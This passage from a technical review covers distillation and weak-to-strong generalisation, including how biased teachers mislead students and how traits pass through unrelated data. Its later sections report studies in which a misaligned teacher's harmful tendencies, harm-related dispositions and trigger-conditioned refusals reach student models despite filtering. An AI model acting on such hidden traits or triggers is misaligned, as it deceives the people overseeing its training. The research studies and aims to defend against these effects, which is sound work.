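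The teacher's representation entangles the core feature with the group feature. It contains $p_T$ copies of the core feature, one plain and the others each multiplied by one coordinate of the group feature. The student's representation has the same form but usually fewer copies, so it separates the features better. The plain copy is enough for either network to predict the label, and the extra copies give label noise more ways to affect what the network learns.

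Training has two stages, each with its own minority fraction:

1. The teacher fits a limited set of labelled examples, of which a fraction $\eta_\ell$ belongs to the minority group.
2. The teacher labels new examples, of which a fraction $\eta_u$ belongs to the minority group, and the student fits these pseudolabels.

Let $\eta_t$ be the minority fraction in the test data, and let $s$ measure how far apart the groups are in the teacher's representation. Up to a common factor, the teacher's error is

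$$p_T + (\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 s.$$

With unlimited pseudolabels, and a student whose group coordinates have nothing in common with the teacher's, the student's error is

$$1 + (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 s.$$

If the coordinates overlap, the first term is larger than 1, because the student can copy more of the teacher's noise. Similar networks therefore gain less, which fits the finding by Burns and colleagues about mistakes that are easy to imitate.

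Given enough pseudolabels, the student always improves on its teacher if their data have the same minority fraction, but the gain shrinks with the square of any difference between the fractions. Suppose $p_T=3$, $s=50$, the teacher's data are 40% minority and the test is balanced. The teacher's error is then 3.5, and the student's is 1.0 if its data are also 40% minority. If the student's data are only 10% minority, its error is 5.5, which is worse than the teacher's even with unlimited data.

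More pseudolabels don't help because the teacher's mistakes are consistent. This student can't represent the teacher's extra copies of the core feature, so it learns their average effect on its own data. That average is most accurate when the student's data have the same proportions as the teacher's. With other proportions, the average shifts and changes how the student uses the core feature, and more data only make the student learn the shifted average more precisely.

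However, the formulas are inconsistent with the paper's own setup. Liu and colleagues define the two groups as separate clusters, so the error on a balanced test should be the mean of the two groups' errors. In the example, the teacher's formula gives 11 for the majority and 21 for the minority, but 3.5 for the balanced test. The derivation in effect replaces the two clusters with a single one whose centre depends on the minority fraction. The paper's simulations match the formulas, presumably because they also use data generated from a single cluster.

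The result is different with two clusters. If the student's own group coordinates don't distinguish the groups, the teacher's error is about 3.1 and the student's is about 1.3. The penalty for mismatched fractions still grows with the square of the difference between them, but here it is too small to make the student worse than its teacher.

### Why balancing only the student's data may not help

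The result about balancing still holds after this correction. Suppose the teacher's data are only 5% minority and the other numbers stay the same. With two clusters, the teacher's error on a balanced test is about 9. A student's error is 1 if its data are also 5% minority and about 4 if they are balanced. Balancing the student's data therefore makes it much worse than leaving them unbalanced, though still better than its teacher.

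A teacher trained on few minority examples labels them unreliably, so balancing the student's data adds more unreliable labels. Balancing can stop a student from relearning a spurious feature, but it doesn't correct a biased teacher's labels. The wading-bird students described earlier did best on transfer data without the spurious digits, but their teachers' labels were nearly always right.

Comparing the groups' errors would not reveal the problem, because in this example the student trained on balanced data has the same error of about 4 on both groups. Liu and colleagues also point out that a biased teacher can make a student less accurate even when the student treats the groups equally.

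### Ten pairs of image models

Liu and colleagues tested the theory with five pretrained image models, which they combined into ten teacher-student pairs. They trained only a new last layer on each model. Besides Waterbirds, they used BFFHQ (faces labelled young or old, with gender as the spurious feature), ImageNet-9 (objects on backgrounds that match their class) and their own BG-COCO (cats indoors and dogs outdoors). They kept the teacher's data fixed and increased the minority fraction in the student's data.

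The table shows how many pairs changed in the predicted direction. The gain is the student's average accuracy on balanced test data minus the teacher's. A biased teacher is one trained with the dataset's original minority fraction.

| Dataset | Original minority fraction | Balanced teacher: gain rose | Biased teacher: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
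| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The results for balanced teachers are unsurprising, since less biased data should help any student with a reliable teacher. The last column is better evidence for the theory, because few people would expect more balanced data to make a student less accurate. Worst-group accuracy followed the same pattern, with the gain falling for seven or eight of the ten pairs on each of the three datasets that have defined groups. However, the ten pairs share five models, so they are not independent tests.

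When the teacher's and student's data both had the original minority fraction, the average gain across teacher-student pairs was positive on all four datasets. So a strong student can improve on a biased teacher even when its own data are just as biased. Other kinds of mismatch can do more damage. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the strong model often ended up worse than its weak supervisors.

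### Retraining on confident examples

To recover the lost gain, Liu and colleagues add a second round of training:

1. Train the student on the teacher's pseudolabels as usual.
2. Keep the fraction of examples on which the student is most confident.
3. Retrain the student on these examples, still with the teacher's labels, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

That loss is generalised cross-entropy,

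$$L = \frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and $q$ is between 0 and 1. It approaches ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability of only 1%, the example's pull on that label's logit is 0.99 with cross-entropy and about 0.04 with $q=0.7$. The student can therefore keep disagreeing with a label it finds very unlikely.

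The method needs no group labels during training. It improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons across the four datasets and two mismatched settings. The next table gives the relative improvement in worst-group accuracy over ordinary weak-to-strong training, averaged over model pairs. An improvement of 32% would raise a score of 50% to 66%.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher, biased student data | Biased teacher, balanced student data |
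|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10.1% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 11.8% | 3.7% |

On ImageNet-9, which has no defined worst group, average accuracy improved by 12.2% and 11.2%. On Waterbirds, the method also beat the confidence loss from Burns and colleagues in both settings.

Selecting confident examples mattered most when the teacher was biased. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while replacing the method's loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4. With a balanced teacher, the drops were 3.6 and 5.2 points. Burns and colleagues had tried the method's loss on language tasks without selecting confident examples, and found no benefit.

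### When confidence selects the wrong examples

When the teacher was biased and the student data was balanced, the examples students were most confident about came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels. The method therefore works partly by discarding minority examples, which brings the student's data closer to the proportions in the teacher's data. DeTT and early readouts instead give minority examples extra weight. Both approaches make sense, because DeTT and early readouts start from a robust teacher, whose labels for minority examples are mostly right.

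The method also helped when the teacher was balanced and the student's data were biased, even though discarding minority examples in that setting could remove the best evidence against the spurious feature. Liu and colleagues suggest that all the relevant features are clear in confident examples, so the student doesn't learn to depend on just one. That is plausible, but they show which groups the confident examples came from only for biased teachers.

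Confidence is most misleading when the student has already learned the teacher's mistake. Suppose both networks rely on the background and classify a waterbird on land as a landbird. The student may be very confident, so the method keeps the example and trains on the wrong label again. Generalised cross-entropy doesn't help here, because it discounts only labels to which the student assigns a low probability. Distillation can also make students overconfident, as it did with some of the text models described earlier. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from its error bounds that the weak model must be well calibrated and that the student should not train for too long on the weak model's labels.

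Nam and colleagues used generalised cross-entropy to make a model more biased, as part of a method for finding exceptions. Liu and colleagues say their use is different because they apply the loss to a teacher's labels on a confident subset. The distinction is fair if the subset's labels are correct, but not if the student is confidently wrong. The obvious test would be a biased teacher with equally biased student data, but they report results for their method only in the two mismatched settings.

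A developer would also need to know which dataset is biased. For biased teachers, Liu and colleagues considered keeping only 20%, 40% or 60% of the examples, to ensure the selection favoured the majority. For balanced teachers, they also considered 80% and 100%.

### What the regression model leaves out

In this theory, the teacher's bias comes entirely from limited, noisy data. With unlimited labelled data, the teacher would learn the correct rule even if minority examples were rare, because its representation contains the whole core feature. A real teacher may be unable to detect part of the core feature, and more data of the same kind would not fix that.

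In *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lei distinguishes two reasons why a student might surpass its teacher. The student may have knowledge the teacher lacks, or it may use data more efficiently. The regression model covers only the second reason. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which the teacher has unlimited data and all its error comes from a limited representation. The student may then inherit the teacher's blind spots, as in Wu and colleagues' linear model from *What Makes a Strong Model?*, described earlier.

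The student in the regression model also has no simplicity bias. It finds the best linear fit exactly, so it learns even the directions that gradual training would learn slowly, and the group feature alone carries no information about the label. The model can therefore describe how a student inherits a teacher's errors, but not how it relearns an easy feature from the transfer data. A student strongly biased toward the background might benefit more from balanced data than the theory predicts.

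Finally, the theory keeps both networks' representations fixed, as the image experiments did. Fine-tuning a whole network can change which features it encodes. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on their language models with correct labels. The probes' average accuracy was 72%, but it rose to 78% when the models had first been fine-tuned on the weak labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that weak labels can bring out features the student learned in pretraining, and that early stopping keeps the student from forgetting others. Neither result shows whether biased labels would bring out the core feature or the spurious one.

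## Language models trained on other models' outputs

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), based on the text so far. Each position in a text is therefore a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes. Developers distil language models in three main ways:

- The teacher writes answers to a set of prompts, and the student trains on that text. Each token is a hard label, sampled from the teacher's probabilities.
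- The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These are soft labels.
- The student writes its own answers, and the teacher scores them token by token. This is on-policy distillation.

A student that trains only on its teacher's text never sees what should follow one of its own mistakes, which is the main reason for on-policy distillation. In a common version, the score for token $y_t$ is

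$$A_t = \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Training makes a token less likely when $A_t$ is positive and more likely when it is negative. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, $A_t$ is 2.3, and training pushes the student strongly away from that token. If the teacher gives it 0.9, $A_t$ is −0.6.

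### Scores that do not depend on the question

*When Teachers Mislead* (Jiang, Ye et al., 2026) argues that these scores can reflect the teacher's formatting habits and general expectations about language instead of the question. A teacher may give a low probability to valid reasoning because it isn't in the teacher's usual style, or a high probability to a stock phrase that the question does not support. The paper calls a score a spurious signal if it hardly depends on the prompt and is large enough to strongly affect training. Formally, the first condition is that the prompt and $A_t$ have low mutual information given the answer so far, so knowing the prompt would tell you little more about the score.

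This quantity is impractical to compute for long texts, so they approximate it by deleting the prompt:

1. Compute $A_t$ for every token in the student's answer.
2. Remove the prompt, keep the answer so far, and compute $A_t$ again.
3. Leave a token out of the loss if the two values are unusually close and the original $A_t$ is unusually large in either direction.

Suppose $A_t$ is 2.3 for a word in an answer about a chart. If $A_t$ is still 2.2 without the chart and the question, the method drops the word. If $A_t$ falls to 0.4, the score depended on the prompt, so the method keeps the word. The method also limits how much of the total loss it can remove.

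The table gives average benchmark scores. For the visual tasks, the student had 2 billion parameters and the teacher had 35 billion. For mathematics, the student had 1.7 billion and the teacher had 4 billion.

| Model | Visual understanding | Visual reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 46.5 | 55.2 | 12.4 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 50.5 | 60.4 | 28.5 |
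| Best earlier method of choosing tokens | 52.3 | 61.6 | 29.3 |
| Spurious signals removed | 54.0 | 63.5 | 30.4 |
| Teacher | 70.0 | 75.6 | 62.4 |

Removing spurious signals added 1.9 to 3.5 points, closing a small part of the remaining gap to the teacher. The choice of tokens mattered, since the method raised scores on two visual reasoning benchmarks by 5.0 and 3.1 points, while dropping a similar number of random tokens changed them by +0.4 and −1.2. In mathematics, spurious signals almost disappeared early in training, but in the visual tasks they persisted throughout.

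In a sample from the visual understanding tasks, about 70% of the dropped tokens were content words and only 21% were punctuation or formatting. Most of the content words had appeared earlier in the text, so the scores may have depended largely on repetition.

A spurious signal is different from a spurious feature. Suppose a teacher answers "contradiction" whenever the prompt contains "never". Its scores change a lot when the prompt is removed, so the method treats them as reliable and keeps them. The method can also drop useful corrections. If a student writes "3 × 4 = 13", a good teacher gives "13" a low probability with or without the question. Jiang and colleagues prove that signals independent of the prompt contribute little to improvement, but the proof excludes corrections like this one because it counts only improvements that can't be predicted from the answer alone. The experiments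 don't plant a known habit in a teacher and check whether students copy it, so they are better evidence that filtering raises accuracy than of what students inherit.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) tests more directly what the scores depend on. The teacher in this kind of self-distillation is a copy of the student that also has a worked solution in its prompt. The paper reports that a solution to a different problem still pushed the student in a similar direction, with a cosine of 0.63, where 1 would be the same direction. This is probably because the prompt also changed the teacher's style of reasoning.

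Larger teachers may give less reliable scores. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) compared teachers' scores with whether the student's answers were correct. The two disagreed 30.6% of the time for a teacher with 4 billion parameters and 50.6% for one with 235 billion. According to the paper, this is because a small student's text differs more from what a large teacher would write. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, though, since a correct answer can contain a bad step.

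### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait from data that have no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls in a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these answers, without the owl instruction.

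When they asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, the original model answered "owl" 12% of the time and the student more than 60%. The other four animals and five trees in the main experiment gave similar results. Several controls narrow down the cause:

- Students showed no comparable increase when the teacher had no such instruction, or had one about a different animal, so training on numbers was not enough.
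- Putting the same number lists in the model's prompt, without training on them, had no effect. The model could not simply read the preference from the lists.
- Transfer was unreliable when teacher and student came from different base models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

A harmful trait passed to students in the same way. The teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that often gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of the control teachers. When the training data was the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead of numbers, the rate was about 8%.

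A student can relearn a spurious feature only if some property of its training inputs correlates with the label. Subliminal learning needs no such correlation, since the prompts asking for numbers are unrelated to the teacher's preference for owls. The student picks up the preference from a statistical trace in the teacher's outputs, so balancing the prompts would not prevent this.

### Why a shared starting point matters

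Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on any loss, for example one that makes "owl" a more likely answer. The student then takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. Unless the two steps are exactly perpendicular, the student's step also lowers its own value of the loss the teacher trained on.

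The reason is easiest to see with squared error. Let $\Delta$ be the teacher's step, and let $J(x)$ be the table of how each output on input $x$ responds to each weight. After the teacher's step, its outputs differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. Gradient descent moves the student's weights in proportion to the average of $J(x)^\top J(x)\Delta$, so

$$\Delta_{\text{student}}\cdot\Delta \;\propto\; \mathbb E_x\,\|J(x)\Delta\|^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

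The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are. If the two networks start with different weights, their outputs already differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, and those differences mostly determine the student's step.

The theorem covers a single training step on complete outputs, while the language-model experiments used many steps on sampled and filtered text. The theorem also gives only the direction of the effect, not its size, so the effect could be tiny.

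An experiment with a small image network shows that the effect can be large. The network had ten outputs for the ten digits and 50 extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. The student started with the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised handwritten digits with high accuracy, although it had trained on no digit images or labels. This goes well beyond the earlier experiment by Hinton and colleagues, in which a student learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. The effect disappeared when the student started with different initial weights, but partly returned if the student first learned to match the untrained teacher's extra outputs.

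### How general the effect is

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in a reproduction on three openly available models, but the results varied with the trait and the model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the student of a teacher told to love a particular politician named that politician in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Yet students of teachers told to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B.

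The strength of transmission also depended on the data. Chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did, and single digits transmitted them more strongly than three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Training on the biased lists also disrupted the Qwen students more generally. Only about half of their answers about animals were valid, compared with 99% for the original model.

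These students were fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and adds a small trainable matrix of limited rank to each weight matrix. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on this method. In their experiments, it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. At one rank, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% when tested without one.

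Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with plain gradient descent and still observed transfer, so the claim that LoRA is necessary is too strong. They also observed transfer between models with different initial weights, training data or architectures, though it was usually much weaker. Among Pythia students that beat every control, the median rise in the target animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data. These results are consistent with the theorem, which proves that a shared starting point is sufficient for transfer but not that it is necessary.

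The signal in the numbers can be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the first numbers in those lists, which removed any pattern in their order. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Students from OLMo, another model family, acquired only 5% to 36%.

The signal is much easier to see when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, students wrote ordinary text that didn't mention the target animal, then trained to match the teacher's probabilities on that text. The teacher's ten most likely tokens included words related to its favourite animal more than a hundred times as often as the original model's did. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. When students trained on only the ten most likely tokens,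 removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it between the 160-million-parameter Pythia teacher and the 410-million-parameter student. Removing a trait from the text therefore gives little protection if the student also trains on the teacher's probabilities.

### How small differences add up

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, propose a mechanism for training on sampled text. For each list $r$ that a teacher writes in answer to a prompt $p$, they calculate a preference gap:

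$$G = \log P(r \mid \text{biased instruction},\, p) - \text{average of } \log P(r \mid \text{neutral instruction},\, p).$$

The mean of $G$ over the biased teacher's own lists is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's output at all. An average gap of 0.05 would mean that a typical list is about 5% more likely with the biased instruction. This difference is far too small to notice in one list, but over 10,000 lists the gaps add up to 500.

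According to this account, each example pushes the student's probabilities slightly in the direction the biased instruction would have changed them. These pushes accumulate, while most other effects of training cancel out. The experiments support this. An example's gap barely predicted the effect of a single training step on it, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. But when ten students trained on groups of examples with different average gaps, the correlation between gap and total movement after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. The gap was less consistently related to behaviour. In Llama, sorting a misaligned teacher's data by gap made little difference to how often students gave malicious answers.

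The researchers then added a penalty for moving too far in this direction, which reduced malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the number task. However, developers can only measure a trait's direction if they know what the trait is, so the penalty would not protect against a trait nobody suspects. The mechanism may also explain why transfer between different models is weaker, because a biased instruction that makes a list more likely for the teacher may not do so for the student.

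### Broad traits and conditional behaviour

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used correct answers to science questions instead of lists of numbers, which are an artificial test. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B to make opposite choices in scenarios where pursuing a goal could harm people. They then had both versions answer the same ordinary science questions and trained students with different base models on the correct answers.

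The students' choices shifted towards their teacher's. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of new scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. Much of the effect came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have continued the text differently. Leaving these tokens out of the loss reduced the gap between students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens had little effect on Qwen's gap and slightly widened Granite's.

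The disposition also passed through on-policy distillation, where the teachers only scored text that the students wrote, with gaps of 7.4 and 9.1 points. Transfer from a second teacher, Mistral Small, was weaker. None of the teachers consistently changed how often students refused harmful requests, so a student can inherit one disposition without the rest of its teacher's safety behaviour.

A broad disposition affects many ordinary answers, but a conditional behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the transfer of knowledge from a benchmark with the transfer of a tendency to refuse requests that contain a rare trigger. The knowledge could pass to students even through lists of numbers. A small Qwen student scored 56.3% on held-out science questions when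 its teacher had trained on the benchmark, and 47.4% when its teacher had not. Gemma students hardly changed on this test, and most experiments were run only once.

Students trained on text sampled from the teacher did not learn its conditional refusals. They refused triggered requests 1.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% for models with no distillation and 20.5% for students trained on the teacher's probabilities. A likely reason is that a teacher's answers to ordinary prompts rarely show how it behaves when the trigger is present, while its probabilities contain more information about that behavior at every token.

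A student that shows a conditional behaviour may not have inherited it from its teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) compared distilled students with students trained on the same prompts without a teacher. When a small share of the transfer prompts contained the trigger, some students learned the behaviour almost as well without a teacher as with one, so they had mostly relearned it from the data. Others learned it only with the teacher's help, and training students on the teacher's text alone showed that much of this help came from the text. The circumstances in which a student showed the behaviour also matched its transfer data, even when the teacher showed the behaviour more widely.

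When no transfer prompt contained the trigger, Sumit and colleagues found essentially no transfer, even though their students also trained on the teacher's probabilities. This seems to conflict with the 20.5% from Mansurov and colleagues, but the two studies counted refusals differently. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal. Mansurov and colleagues also searched for their teacher's exact refusal and found it in no distilled student's answers, because the students refused in other words. Finding no exact refusals is therefore weak evidence that a student has inherited nothing. The triggers and training losses also differed, which may explain some of the disagreement.

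### What carries over from image classifiers

Like image classifiers, language models can learn a behaviour from the transfer data itself, so experiments need a control student trained on that data without the teacher. The extra information in soft labels helps when the teacher is robust, but it is also another way for the student to pick up unwanted behaviour.

Changing the transfer data is a less complete remedy for language models. It can stop a student from relearning a visible correlation, but it doesn't remove a trait that the teacher's outputs carry. For subliminal learning from sampled text, using a teacher with a different base model from the student's usually protects better than filtering. However, "Imprinting" shows that even this can fail when the text is richer than a list of numbers.

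A trigger resembles an extreme spurious feature, since it is rare but determines the answer when it appears. An ordinary spurious feature, such as the word "never" in a pair of sentences, occurs in many prompts, so a teacher's reliance on it should pass to a student through sampled text more easily. These studies do not test that prediction. The closest evidence comes from the text classifiers BERT and T5, which often lost some of their robustness in distillation. Chormai and colleagues studied only images with artificial correlations and left natural correlations and other kinds of data to future work. Cheng and colleagues suggest guiding students with counterfactual examples, which change only one feature of an input, but have not yet tried this during distillation.

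It is also unknown whether giving extra weight to exceptions, which protects Waterbirds classifiers, would protect a student that writes long answers. A long answer may depend on the spurious feature at only a few tokens, so a developer would have to find those tokens as well as the prompts that need extra weight.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them, but the prompts stay the same. If the correct answer is "contradiction" for every prompt that contains "never", a student that relies on the word will answer correctly, and a robust teacher will give its answers high probabilities. If some prompts break the pattern, the student will get those wrong, and the teacher will give its answers low probabilities. On-policy distillation might then correct the student faster than training on the teacher's text, because it trains directly on the student's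 mistakes. To test this, researchers could plant a cue in the prompts, distil the same robust teacher in all three ways, and measure how much each student's answers change when only the cue changes.
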